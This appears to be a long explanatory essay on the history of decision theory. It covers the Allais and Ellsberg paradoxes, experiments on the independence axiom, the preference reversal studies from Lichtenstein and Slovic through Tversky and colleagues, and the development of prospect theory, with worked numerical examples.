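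In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, used Savage's reflective test against Savage's own theory. He described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people he asked would rather bet $100 on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the opposite, so no probabilities can fit both. Ellsberg put such choices to leading theorists and gave them time to reconsider. Moscati recounts that Samuelson obeyed the axioms, Marschak cheerfully broke them, and Savage also broke them and stood by his choices.

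### What Allais was arguing

Economists were already defending expected utility theory as a norm when Allais produced his counterexample, which helps explain why the counterexample did so little damage. Mongin rejects the view that they adopted this defence only after Allais had proved the theory wrong as a description of people, and the dates favour him. Marschak and Samuelson had stopped defending the theory as a description before the paradox existed, and Savage's own conference paper was already mainly normative. The letters Moscati studied also show Savage revising his reasons for supporting the theory in 1950. *Facts, Norms and Expected Utility Functions*, by Jallais, Pradier and Teira, comes closer to the view Mongin rejects, saying that Savage turned to the normative reading after Allais had tested him.

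Allais, too, was challenging the theory as a standard of rational choice, not as a description of behavior. Heukelom argues that he treated every axiom as an empirical claim that observation could overturn, but the 1953 article fits Mongin's reading better. Allais began it by saying that everyone, including the Americans, agreed the theory did not fit real people. The remaining question was whether it fit rational people, and he thought it would be circular to answer by appealing to the axioms. He proposed a less demanding definition, under which a rational person ranks options consistently, uses objective probabilities where they exist, and never prefers a gamble that offers worse chances throughout. Someone who chooses A and D can meet all these conditions.

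In case his opponents found that definition as arbitrary as theirs, Allais added what he called an experimental definition of rationality. Under this definition, economists would find people they had independent reasons to consider rational and see how they chose. Later in 1952 he sent out a long questionnaire and kept about a hundred sets of answers from selected correspondents and members of his Paris seminar. When he finally published some results in 1979, he reported that 46 per cent had violated expected utility theory in the famous pair of choices.

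This is a poor sample, and the method is obviously weak because Allais decided who counted as rational and favoured people with scientific training like his own. Even if he chose well, their answers would support only the modest conclusion that a rational person may choose A and D. Mongin notes that Allais was tempted by the stronger conclusion that following the axioms can sometimes be irrational. He did act on his views, though. In 1953 he advised on mining exploration in Algeria by weighing the expected gain against the probability of ruin, which accounts for risk in a way the expected utility formula does not allow.

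### Whether reason requires independence

The best argument for independence is still the one that persuaded Samuelson. Goods bought together can affect each other's value, as a left shoe does a right one, but a lottery winner gets only one of the possible prizes. It is therefore hard to see why the prizes that were not drawn should affect how much the winner values the one that was.

Allais replied at the conference that Samuelson was reasoning as if the draw had already happened. A person chooses before it, when all the outcomes are still possible, and may reasonably care how they combine. An 11% chance of a million makes the million certain if the other 89% also brings a million, but leaves it unlikely if the other 89% brings nothing. Allais thought a cautious person could rationally accept a lower average in return for a narrower spread of results.

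Later defenders of the axiom turned to plans. Suppose a first draw sends you home with nothing 89% of the time, and otherwise lets you choose between a sure million and L. Seen from the start, this is the choice between C and D, so someone with Allais's preferences plans to take L. But if she survives the draw, a certain million is in front of her, and she may well want it after all. Her plan and her later choice then conflict, and she might even pay to change course. (Arguments that capable AI systems will obey the axioms rely on similar losses.)

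The economist Mark Machina answered in 1989 that this argument assumes she will ignore the risk she has just run. If she cares about the whole gamble, including the outcomes that did not happen, she can stick to her plan and take L. Her choices are then consistent, but she must turn down a guaranteed million because of an 89% chance of nothing that she no longer faces. Some people will find this stranger than breaking the axiom.

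The case for independence therefore rests on a further principle, that outcomes which can no longer happen should not affect a choice. The principle is attractive, but a person can reject it and still rank options consistently. Transitivity is easier to defend, because someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has not ranked the three options.

### Experiments that asked for reasons

By the end of the 1950s most people in the field regarded the paradox as an anecdote, according to Jallais and colleagues. Rigorous experiments began only in the 1960s. *Econometrica* had published the example promptly, though in French, so journal editors were not to blame for the delay. Allais did not publish his data for a quarter of a century. Psychologists ran experiments on gambling mostly to measure utility curves, and the prominent decision psychologist Ward Edwards dismissed Allais's questionnaire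 as unusable. The theorists who did discuss the paradox, such as Savage and Howard Raiffa, wanted to show how a reader could be talked out of the paradoxical choices.

Four studies between 1968 and 1979 tested whether people could be talked out of the paradoxical choices. Kenneth MacCrimmon gave 38 business people a version of the problem based on an urn of 100 numbered balls, arranged much like Savage's tickets, and about 40 per cent made them. He then showed the participants two written answers, one defending each side, and interviewed them. They moved towards the axiom during the interviews, but an interviewer trying to clear up a misunderstanding can easily sound as if he is giving the right answer.

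Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky therefore dropped the interview in 1974. Their 29 subjects each made the choices, read an argument against their own answer, and chose again. Seventeen chose Allais's way in the final round. In a second experiment, different subjects rated the two arguments before choosing. This time the ratings tended to favour Allais, but the choices favoured expected utility. Slovic and Tversky could not reconcile the two results. In a study published the same year, Herbert Moskowitz let subjects discuss the problem among themselves. Some moved towards the theory, but a sizeable group would not change their answers.

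The most elaborate of these studies, by MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson in 1979, had only 19 subjects. They made a long series of choices and then rated their agreement with general rules of conduct from 0 to 10. On average, they rated a rule favouring certainty higher than rules based on expected utility. Even the ten subjects whose choices in Allais-type problems fully obeyed the theory preferred the certainty rule. A 2017 doctoral thesis by V. Eli used the method again and looked only at subjects whose choices matched the rules they endorsed. More of them sided with Allais than with expected utility.

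These studies are small, their results are untidy, and they cannot establish whether independence is a true principle of reason. But they do undermine the comparison with arithmetic mistakes. People who get a long division wrong usually accept the correction once they see it, whereas many of these subjects read the case for the axiom and kept their choices. This matters especially for Savage's defence, because he had based the axiom's authority on what people accept after reflection.

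Economists then largely stopped asking whether the paradoxical choices could be rational. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky reported that 61 per cent of their subjects made both paradoxical choices in a version with smaller prizes, against 27 to 42 per cent in most earlier studies. They attributed this to the extra weight people give to outcomes that are certain, but did not ask whether the subjects had good reasons. Mongin dates the modern reading of the paradox to their paper. From then on, decision theorists treated the paradox as an empirical refutation of expected utility theory and neglected Allais's argument about rational people.

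### Theories without independence

Once theorists accepted the paradox as a fact, they soon developed explanations for it. Three theories published in 1982 show how much of the old model theorists wanted to keep.

Machina dropped independence but assumed that preferences change smoothly as probabilities change. Near any given gamble, a person then behaves almost exactly like an expected-utility maximiser, just as a curve looks straight up close. Her utility function may differ from one gamble to another. Machina added the hypothesis that people become more cautious when the gambles they face are better overall. A and B are much better than C and D, so she chooses the safer gamble from the first pair and the riskier one from the second. Because a utility function still approximately describes her choices near each gamble, economists could keep many of their existing results about risk and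 insurance.

John Quiggin's theory, now known as rank-dependent utility, changes how probabilities enter the formula. Let w(p) be the weight a person gives to a chance p of getting a given outcome or better. The weight on an outcome is w(the chance of getting that outcome or better) minus w(the chance of getting something better). Suppose winning nothing has utility 0, winning 1 million has 0.85 and winning 5 million has 1. Under expected utility theory, A is worth 0.85 and B about 0.857, while C is worth about 0.094 and D 0.10, so the person should choose B and D. Now let w(0.10) = 0.18, w(0.11) = 0.19 and w(0.99) = 0.92. A is still worth 0.85, but B falls to 0.18 + (0.92 − 0.18) × 0.85, or about 0.81. C is worth 0.19 × 0.85, or about 0.16, and D is worth 0.18. The person now chooses A and D, because a drop from certainty to 99% matters much more to her than a drop from 11% to 10%.

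Quiggin's calculation uses ranks because a theory that distorts each probability separately can imply that people will choose a gamble that is plainly worse than another. Using ranks rules this out. His method also supports Allais on a point of logic, because it shows that a person can rank gambles consistently, never choose a plainly worse one, and still choose A and D.

Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's regret theory made a more radical change. Its agent compares what she gets with what the other option would have paid in the same circumstances, and dislikes large disappointments disproportionately. The value of an option therefore depends on the alternative, and her preferences can be circular. The theory can produce Allais's pattern when each gamble has its own draw, but not when the gambles use Savage's tickets, because the comparisons on tickets 1 to 11 are the same in both choices.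 MacCrimmon's business people often chose A and D even with that kind of layout, so regret cannot be the whole explanation.

Małecka cites Starmer's observation that economists were willing to relax independence to improve their descriptions but reluctant to give up either transitivity or the rule against choosing plainly worse gambles. She also notes the philosopher Francesco Guala's view that regret theory was accepted only as a description. This suggests that economists cared whether an axiom sounded reasonable, as well as whether it was accurate. They may also have kept transitivity because an agent without a consistent ranking is hard to put into a model of a market.

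The normative defence does not explain why applied economists kept using expected utility theory. The theory dominated the analysis of risk until about 1990, and *Risk and choice* describes it as still the most widely used, especially in public economics, macroeconomics, game theory and the economics of information. Much of the applied work tries to predict what people will do, and Samuelson had called the theory insignificant for that purpose in 1952.

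## Preference reversals: an anomaly economists confirmed and set aside

People who make Allais's choices break the independence axiom, but they can still rank every gamble from best to worst. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) reported behaviour that seemed to rule out even a consistent ranking. They asked people to choose between two bets and later to price each bet separately. Many people chose one bet but put a higher price on the other, a pattern now called preference reversal.

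The two bets in each pair paid about the same on average. The "P bet" offered a high probability of a small win, and the "$ bet" offered a lower probability of a large one. In one pair, the payoffs were points that the experimenters later converted into money:

- P bet: 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points and 1 in 36 of losing 100 (average 386)
- $ bet: 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points and 25 in 36 of losing 150 (average 385)

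One college student, whose interview Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, saw this pair three times and chose the P bet every time. When he named the lowest price at which he would sell each bet, he asked 400 points for the P bet on all three occasions, but 500, 650 and then 550 for the $ bet. Asked whether he was satisfied with his answers, he said he was. His final prices lead to a contradiction:

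1. The $ bet is worth 550 points to him.
2. He would rather have 550 points than 400.
3. The P bet is worth 400 points to him.
4. If his preferences are transitive, he must prefer the $ bet to the P bet. But he chose the P bet.

A trader could exploit him with the usual cycle of trades, selling him the $ bet for 550 points, taking it back in exchange for the P bet, and then buying the P bet from him for 400. He would lose 150 points and own neither bet.

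The contradiction disappears if his preferences are not transitive, or if his prices and choices express different preferences. Economists normally assume that prices and choices express the same preferences, which they call procedure invariance. In *Preference Reversal*, Braga (2003) treats this assumption as more basic than transitivity, because any theory in which people pick what they like best needs their preferences to stay the same however someone asks about them.

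### From students to casino gamblers

Lichtenstein and Slovic had predicted the reversals from an earlier study, in which people's choices between bets depended mostly on the probabilities, while the prices they put on bets depended mostly on the amounts of money. They thought that people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount to win and adjusting it downwards too little for everything else, whereas a choice between two bets has no such starting point. Adjusting too little matters little for a P bet, which is almost certain to pay, but it leaves the price of a $ bet much too high.

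In one of their three experiments, 173 male undergraduates chose between imaginary bets and then named selling prices, and 127 of them reversed every time they had chosen a P bet. The students had rated these preferences as strongly as the ones they later stuck to, so indifference does not explain the result. In another experiment, 66 students named the most they would pay for a bet, and reversals were less common. Expected utility theory permits some reversals with buying prices, since paying for a bet changes the amounts the buyer can end up with, but it permits none with selling prices, where they were more frequent.

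The remaining experiment had only 14 subjects, but they played for money and made each decision three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. To get honest prices, the experimenters used a method that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak had published in 1964. The subject names a minimum selling price, and a roulette wheel then produces an offer. If the offer is at least as high as the price, the subject receives that amount. Otherwise, the subject plays the bet. Asking for more than the bet is worth can only cause the subject to miss a good offer, because the price named has no effect on the offer.

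Lichtenstein and Slovic then moved the experiment to the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, as they describe in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972; journal version 1973). A professional dealer ran the game for ten weeks, and 44 people, including seven Las Vegas dealers, completed it with their own money. They could choose chips worth up to $5, but nobody chose chips worth more than 25 cents. Even so, one player lost $82.75.

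| Experiment | Stakes | P-bet choices reversed by the prices | $-bet choices reversed by the prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971, selling prices | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 1971, buying prices | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 1971, selling prices | Points converted to cash | 56% | 11% |
| Las Vegas, favourable bets | Players' own money | 81% | 10% |

Random mistakes would not normally produce such a lopsided pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this with a model in which each subject has one true preference but sometimes misreports it when choosing or pricing. If p is the probability that a subject truly prefers the P bet, fitting the model to the three 1971 experiments requires p(1 − p) to equal 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270. But p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25, so no value of p fits any of the three.

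The casino game also included bets that lost money on average. Lichtenstein and Slovic expected players to start from the amount they might lose, and so to be too pessimistic about the $ bet, which carried the larger loss. Players should then sometimes choose the $ bet but price the P bet higher. They did so in 76% of the cases where they had chosen the $ bet, although Lichtenstein and Slovic had to leave out about a third of the unfavourable pairs, mostly because players had treated one of the bets as worth having. This result rules out one simple explanation of the main finding, that players named high prices because they wanted to keep their bets and play them, since that habit would have made reversals less common among the losing bets.

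At the end of the 1971 cash experiment, the researchers interviewed 11 subjects who had reversed and pressed them to change their answers. Six did so after a little persuasion, three more did after hearing how a trader could exploit them, and two refused. The pressure makes this weak evidence about what people accept on reflection, but it suggests that people are more committed to transitivity than to independence. Many subjects in experiments on the Allais paradox still rejected independence after hearing the case for it.

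### Grether and Plott try to remove the effect

David Grether and Charles Plott, economists at the California Institute of Technology, suspected that the psychologists' methods had created the effect. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they listed possible explanations and designed experiments to test or exclude them.

| Possible explanation | What Grether and Plott did |
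|---|---|
| Subjects had little reason to answer carefully | Paid one group a fixed $7 and let another play for real money |
| Winnings during the session changed subjects' attitude to risk | Drew one decision at random at the end and paid only for that |
| Subjects were indifferent between the bets | Let them answer that they did not care |
| Subjects named high prices out of a seller's habit of bargaining | Asked some for the exact sum they considered as good as the bet, without mentioning a sale |
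| Subjects were confused or unsophisticated | Gave careful instructions to students from economics and political science classes |
| Subjects expected psychologists to deceive them | Ran the experiments as economists |

None of this removed the effect. Subjects on fixed pay reversed 56% of their choices of the P bet, and those playing for money reversed 70%. Removing the language of buying and selling made little difference. Grether and Plott concluded that the inconsistency was more than a failure of transitivity, and might mean that people do not optimise anything, even in very simple choices. The explanation that survived their tests was the psychologists' own, that people process information differently when they choose than when they set a price.

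Other economists doubted the result and ran their own experiments. Werner Pommerehne, Friedrich Schneider and Peter Zweifel multiplied the payoffs by 100, but in play money that entitled subjects to a share of a fixed pot of 2,000 Swiss francs. Their subjects reversed 45% of their P-bet choices, against 67% for the same pairs in Grether and Plott's experiment. Braga finds it ironic that this attempt to encourage rational decisions relied partly on subjects being impressed by large numbers. Robert Reilly put each subject's $4 stake on the desk at the start, because earlier subjects had told him that the gains and losses did not feel real. He also told some subjects the average payoff of each bet. Reversals became less common but did not disappear.

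### Which assumption to give up

Once economists accepted the result, theorists tried to fit it into a model of maximisation. Loomes and Sugden argued in 1983 that their regret theory, which allows circular preferences, could explain it. In this theory, a person can prefer the P bet to the $ bet, the $ bet to a sum of money, and the same sum to the P bet. The reversals are then real violations of transitivity, but the person is still maximising something.

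Charles Holt, in 1986, and Edi Karni and Zvi Safra, in 1987, attributed the reversals to violations of the independence axiom instead. Holt pointed out that Grether and Plott had paid subjects for one randomly drawn decision, so a subject's answers together formed one large gamble. A subject whose preferences satisfy the independence axiom should still answer each question as if it were the only one, but if the preferences violate the axiom, the best answer to one question may depend on the others.

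Karni and Safra found a similar problem in the pricing method. A seller who names a price is choosing a gamble that could result in any offer above that price or in the bet itself. If independence fails, the best price to name may differ from what the bet is worth to the seller. Karni and Safra showed that someone with rank-dependent utility, whose preferences are transitive, could sensibly choose the P bet and name a higher price for the $ bet. Braga notes that economists had used the method for more than a decade before anyone noticed that it relied on independence.

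This repair was attractive because the Allais paradox had already led theorists to develop several theories without independence. But it could not explain all the existing data. Grether and Plott's subjects on fixed pay had reversed more than half of their P-bet choices, even though their answers did not affect their earnings. The Las Vegas players had played out every bet they chose, so Holt's point about random payment did not apply to them, although Karni and Safra's point about pricing did.

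Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated the explanations in a 1990 paper in the *American Economic Review*. They used subjects' prices only to rank the bets. For a randomly drawn pair, the subject would play either the bet they had chosen or the bet they had priced higher. Nobody sold a bet, which avoided the problem Karni and Safra had found in the selling method. Subjects still reversed their preferences at about the usual rate.

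They also asked subjects to choose between each bet and a sum of money set in advance. For the student who priced the P bet at 400 points and the $ bet at 550, a suitable sum would be 500. If he takes the $ bet over 500 points, and 500 points over the P bet, his preferences are circular, because he has also chosen the P bet over the $ bet. If he takes the 500 points over either bet, then 550 was too high a price for the $ bet, and his choices are transitive. When the sum fell between a subject's two prices in this way, Tversky and his colleagues could sort the reversals into four groups:

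| What the extra choices revealed | Share of reversals |
|---|---|
| Circular preferences | 10% |
| $ bet priced too high | 66% |
| P bet priced too low | 6% |
| $ bet priced too high and P bet too low | 18% |

Most subjects' choices were therefore transitive, but their prices for the $ bet were inconsistent with those choices, as Lichtenstein and Slovic had said in 1971. This supported the transitivity axiom but still challenged the rational-choice model as a whole, because weakening one axiom about preferences cannot accommodate a failure of procedure invariance. Some psychologists concluded that people partly construct their preferences when asked about them.

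Guala (2000), in *Artefacts in experimental economics*, presents the dispute over the pricing method as a rare case in which experiments both started and settled a controversy in economics. Work on the causes of reversals continued, and Collins and James (2015) found fewer reversals when people answered in probabilities instead of money. This fits the idea that a question about money makes people give too much weight to the money at stake.

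### Whether markets remove reversals

Economists also had reason to discount the anomaly because traders might learn to avoid it. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu tested this in 1990 by making subjects who reversed carry out the losing trades. These subjects bought the $ bet at their own price, exchanged it for the P bet and sold that back for less. After two rounds few of them still reversed, and they also avoided reversals with new pairs of bets. In later experiments, Todd Cherry, Jason Shogren and their colleagues found that the lesson carried over to hypothetical choices about experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear.

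These experiments show that people can learn to be consistent when each inconsistency quickly costs them money. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, doubt that this tells us much about ordinary markets, because shoppers rarely meet anyone who leads them through a cycle of trades that leaves them poorer. Professional traders may profit from inconsistent prices, but most consumers notice the effects only indirectly.

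Traders in an ordinary market can also make many mistakes without losing anything. Suppose a bet is worth 385 points to a seller who asks 550 for it. If the market price is 300, her mistake makes no difference, because she would not want to sell at that price anyway. She loses out only if the price is between 385 and 550, when she misses a sale she would have wanted. Loomes and colleagues reason that repeated trading should therefore correct the mistakes of traders whose bids or offers set the market price, but may leave other traders' mistakes uncorrected.

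James Cox and Grether found in 1996 that reversals became less frequent and less lopsided over a series of auctions. But the sellers also moved their asking prices towards earlier market prices, even though those prices should not have affected what a bet was worth to them. The market price was the second-lowest asking price, so copying it pulled most asking prices down. The effect would be largest for $ bets, because people are less sure what those are worth. So reversals could become rarer without anyone discovering their true preferences.

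Loomes and colleagues controlled for this copying in an experiment that compared reversals with another well-known anomaly, that people demand much more to sell a good than they would pay to buy it. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank as the market was repeated, but the reversals did not, even among the traders who set the price. Economists therefore cannot assume that market experience will remove a particular anomaly.

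### Hausman's separate science

In *On dogmatism in economics*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (1992) used the reception of preference reversals to ask whether economists are dogmatic. Ordinary market data rarely provide a fair test, because when a forecast fails, an economist can reasonably blame an unexpected event or a bad simplification before doubting that people have consistent preferences. A controlled experiment rules out more of these explanations. Hausman picked this case partly because leading economics journals had discussed it so often, and he concedes that one case proves nothing.

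Hausman argues that economists did not treat the theory as beyond refutation. They first tried to explain the reversals away, then reluctantly accepted them, and then researched their causes. In *Casting off Dogmatism* (2023), his updated account of the episode, he traces what dogmatism there was to a commitment to economics as a "separate science". This idea, which goes back to John Stuart Mill, is that a small set of causes accounts for the broad features of economic life. In modern economics those causes are mainly people's consistent preferences and their pursuit of gain. Economists may mention other influences as disturbances in particular cases, but they do not add them to the central theory.

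An economist who thinks this way will judge an explanation by its scope as well as its accuracy. A theory that weakens the independence axiom is acceptable because it still applies to every choice anyone makes. The hypothesis that people start from the amount they could win and adjust too little applies mainly when they have to name a price, and it explains little about saving, wages or trade. This would explain why theorists spent much of the 1980s on regret and independence, even though the psychologists had published a simpler explanation in 1971 and Grether and Plott's tests had not ruled it out.

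Economists can reasonably reply that they published the finding in their most prestigious journals, repeated it under stricter conditions, and dropped several of their own explanations when the evidence went against them. Holt, Karni and Safra had also found a real flaw in the standard method, and the 1990 experiment was more convincing because it avoided part of that flaw. Grether and Plott themselves argued in 1979 that economists should not discard a theory just because it has exceptions, since no available alternative covered nearly as wide a range of behaviour. For example, the finding that people overprice long shots could not replace the demand curve an economist would use to study a petrol tax.

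This reply is a convincing reason to keep the rational-choice model for general use, but a less convincing one to ignore a narrow theory within its own field. Every rival needs equal scope only for someone who demands a single theory for all of economics. Hausman objects to that demand, but not to the continued use of the standard model.

Hausman and Philippe Mongin compared this episode with the dispute over full-cost pricing, in which managers had told economists that they did not set prices to maximise profit. *Historians and Philosophers on Empirical Failures of Neoclassical Economics*, a blog post on such studies, describes the comparison as an attempt to understand the economists without judging them. Machlup and Friedman had dismissed the questionnaires, whereas Grether and Plott ran the preference-reversal experiment themselves. The type of evidence probably explains much of this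 difference. A sceptic can repeat a laboratory experiment with better controls, but cannot easily repeat an interview and check whether the manager's price was the most profitable one.

The comparison also counts against the idea that economists simply reject evidence from outsiders. They investigated the reversals, which psychologists had discovered, more thoroughly than the pricing interviews, which fellow economists had gathered. Still, the psychologists' discipline mattered to some extent. Economists published no response for eight years, and Grether and Plott thought it worth checking whether subjects had behaved oddly because psychologists ran the experiments. The finding became a standard problem in economics only after two economists had reproduced it.

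Preference reversals matter most directly when economists ask people to state a value in money, as in surveys that estimate what a forest or a clean river is worth to the public. Lichtenstein and Slovic had suggested in their casino paper that juries might likewise give too much weight to the sum a plaintiff requests. A narrow theory of how people arrive at monetary values is useful for these surveys and similar work even if it explains nothing about inflation. Cherry and Shogren's experiments were partly an attempt to make people's stated values more consistent. Hausman writes in his *Introduction* (2023) to the new edition of his book that the commitment to a separate science is losing its influence.

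## Prospect theory: which parts economists took and which they left

Economists set aside the psychologists' explanation of preference reversals partly because it applied to so little. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in *Econometrica* in 1979, applied to far more. Its single formula could account for the Allais choices, for people who buy both insurance and lottery tickets, and for the common dislike of bets that might lose money. Barberis (2012), in *Thirty Years of Prospect Theory in Economics*, wrote that the theory was still widely seen as the best description of how people judge risk in experiments. He thought it curious that economics had so few well-known applications of it.

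### Editing and evaluation

In the 1979 theory, a person chooses between gambles in two phases. In the editing phase, she simplifies them. She rounds probabilities and amounts, merges identical prizes, and ignores anything the options have in common. If a gamble pays £30 with probability 0.8 and £20 otherwise, she treats it as a certain £20 plus an 80% chance of another £10. If she notices that one option is plainly worse than another, she drops it.

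In the evaluation phase she gives each remaining gamble a number and picks the highest. For a gamble that pays x with probability p, y with probability q, and otherwise nothing, the usual formula is

V = π(p)v(x) + π(q)v(y)

Prospect theory resembles expected utility theory, with two changes. The value function v applies to gains and losses measured from a reference point, often what the person has now, whereas economists normally apply utility to total wealth. The decision weight π(p) replaces the probability p.

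The value function is also steeper for losses than for gains, so losing £100 hurts more than winning £100 pleases (loss aversion). It flattens in both directions, so the step from £100 to £200 matters more than the step from £1,000 to £1,100 (diminishing sensitivity). Diminishing sensitivity makes people cautious about likely gains but willing to gamble to avoid a likely loss. The decision weights are too high for small probabilities and too low for large ones. These weights are not mistaken beliefs, since a person may know that her chance of winning is one in a thousand and still give the prize more weight than that.

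Most of these ideas had appeared before. The economist Harry Markowitz applied utility to changes in wealth in 1952, and psychologists proposed weighting probabilities in 1948. Starmer and Sugden (2025), in *What Daniel Kahneman thought about economics*, note that Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged such forerunners, and that the combination of ideas was new.

Kahneman and Tversky also did not challenge expected utility theory as a standard for how people should choose. Allais had argued that reasonable people could break the axioms, but Tversky called theorists who defended such choices "lawyers for the misguided". Kahneman said late in life that they had never doubted the theory's appeal as a norm, although he thought the theory "completely impossible psychologically". Economists could therefore accept prospect theory as a description of behavior without giving up their standard of good choice.

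### The 1992 version

The 1979 formula had two defects. It covered only gambles with at most two nonzero outcomes, which excludes almost any decision about buying shares, buying a house or choosing a career. It could also rank a gamble above one that was plainly better.

To see how, suppose that a 5% chance gets a weight of 0.13 and a 10% chance gets 0.19, and let value simply equal money. Consider these options:

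- Gamble S: a 5% chance of $100 and a separate 5% chance of $99
- Gamble T: a 10% chance of $100
- A certain $22

T is clearly better than S. But under prospect theory S is worth 0.13 × 100 + 0.13 × 99, or about 25.9, while T is worth 0.19 × 100 = 19, because two small chances together carry more weight than one chance of the same total size. Editing prevents the bad choice if the person compares S with T and sees that T is better. But her preferences are then circular, because she prefers T to S, S to the $22, and the $22 to T.

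In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) repaired both defects with John Quiggin's rank-based weights. They applied these to gains and losses separately, ranking gains from the best down and losses from the worst up. In the example, the $99 prize now gets a weight of only 0.19 − 0.13 = 0.06, so S is worth 18.9 and falls just below T. The method works for any number of outcomes. Economists normally use this version, called cumulative prospect theory, in applied work.

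Tversky and Kahneman could have kept the old weights by rescaling them and relying on editing to remove the bad options. They preferred the new method partly because many theorists were "reluctant to give up" the rule against choosing plainly worse gambles. They still said that people frame a problem before they evaluate it, but the mathematical theory now described only the evaluation. They also admitted that the new version could not explain why people sometimes choose the worse gamble when its inferiority is hard to see, as they had reported in 1986.

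Starmer later found circular choices of the kind that the 1979 theory implies and the 1992 version rules out. He and Sugden recall teasing Kahneman about this in 1999. Kahneman seemed pleased, said of the decision to drop the editing rule, "That was Amos," and told them that Tversky had been too eager to appeal to economists. This is one side's memory about 25 years later, but it agrees with what the 1992 paper says about theorists' reluctance. The new weights were also harder to work with, so tractability alone does not easily explain why theorists welcomed them, although applied economists did need a formula for gambles with many outcomes.

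### The formulas and a small bet

To estimate the new theory, Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students for three one-hour sessions each. A computer showed a gamble beside a list of certain amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second, finer list then narrowed down the sum that was as good as the gamble. The median answers for four of the gambles were:

| Gamble | Average result | Equally good certain amount |
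|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | +$5 | +$14 |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | +$95 | +$78 |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 |

The students liked long shots at a gain and disliked small risks of a loss, and with high probabilities both attitudes reversed. Tversky and Kahneman found the whole fourfold pattern in 22 of the 25. They summarised the data with these functions:

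v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c), with c = 0.61 for gains and c = 0.69 for losses

The numbers are medians of separate estimates for each student. The 2.25 measures loss aversion, and the exponent of 0.88 measures diminishing sensitivity. As c approaches 1, the weights approach the probabilities.

Now take an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, a bet that most people refuse. The formulas give v(110) = 62.6 and v(−100) = −129.5. The weight on a 50% chance is 0.421 for a gain and 0.454 for a loss, so the bet is worth

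0.421 × 62.6 − 0.454 × 129.5 ≈ −32

Refusing is worth zero, which is more than the bet is worth, so the person refuses. Her refusal is due almost entirely to loss aversion. If the loss-aversion coefficient were 1 instead of 2.25 and everything else stayed the same, the bet would be worth about +0.2 and she would accept it. The medians are a rough summary, though. Under them, the win would have to reach about $274 before she accepted, whereas the students typically asked for $202.

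Expected utility theory has great difficulty explaining this refusal. A person with $50,000 and logarithmic utility, a common textbook choice, would value the bet at about $4.89, only 11 cents less than its average payoff. Matthew Rabin showed in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) that explaining the refusal with a more sharply curved utility function leads to absurd results.

If she refuses the bet at every level of wealth, the $110 gain never adds more utility than the $100 loss takes away. Because each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, the gain adds at least 110 times the value of an extra dollar after she wins, and the loss removes at most 100 times the value of an extra dollar after she loses. An extra dollar is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much after a win as after a loss. Winning leaves her $210 richer than losing, so the value of an extra dollar falls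 by at least an eleventh with each $210 increase in wealth. After 100 such increases, when she is $21,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth less than one ten-thousandth of what it was.

The value of each extra dollar falls so steeply that all possible winnings together are worth at most 2,310 units to her, where one unit is the value she places on a dollar today. Each dollar lost hurts more than the last, and losing $1,680 takes away at least 2,401 units. She must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $1,680 or winning a billion dollars. With a tighter calculation, Rabin shows that she must refuse even if the possible loss is only $1,000.

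Rabin's argument assumes that a person values her final wealth and refuses the same small bet however rich she is. A defender of expected utility can avoid the argument's conclusion by applying utility to gains and losses instead, but that concedes the main point of prospect theory. Dropping the independence axiom may not be enough, since Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, proved that similar arguments apply to general non-expected utility theories. Economists who wanted to explain caution about small bets now had a mathematical as well as an experimental reason to consider reference points.

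### What counts as a gain

Economists have found reference dependence, the idea that people judge outcomes against a reference point, both the most important part of prospect theory and the hardest to use. Barberis blames this difficulty for the slow adoption of the whole theory. Kahneman and Tversky said little about where the reference point comes from. In an experiment, the researcher can suggest one by describing an outcome as a gain or a loss. But an investor might think about her total wealth, her shares as a group or each share separately. She might compare this year's return with zero, the interest on a savings account or the return she had hoped for, and she might check every month or every year. Each of these choices produces a different prediction, and Barberis says that some researchers gave up because they couldn't get a clear one.

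Botond Kőszegi and Rabin proposed a general answer in 2006. People compare what they get with what they recently expected to get. If m(c) is the ordinary utility of an outcome c, and r is the outcome they expected, their total utility is

m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r))

The function μ gives losses more weight than gains. The first term keeps traditional utility in the model, since people care about how much they have as well as about surprises.

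A shopper's expectations alone can determine whether she buys. Suppose she values a coat at 10, it costs 12, and μ counts a loss twice and a gain once. If she expected to buy the coat, buying it gives 10 − 12 = −2, with no gain or loss relative to what she expected. Leaving without it gives her ordinary utility of 0, a loss of the coat that counts as −20, and a gain of 12 in money she had expected to spend, or −8 in total, so she buys it. If she did not expect to buy, leaving gives 0 and buying gives −2 + 10 − 24 = −16, so she leaves.

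To make predictions, Kőszegi and Rabin had to say what the shopper would expect. They filled this gap in the psychological theory with a rationality assumption, rational expectations, which means that people's forecasts match what the model predicts they will face. The shopper can plan only what she will carry out, and among such plans she chooses the best. In this example she would carry out either plan if she made it, so she should plan to leave, since 0 is better than −2. Assuming rational expectations made it easy to apply prospect theory to different subjects without choosing a new reference point each time. But it also requires the shopper to foresee her own behaviour correctly, which is a much stronger assumption than anything in the 1979 paper.

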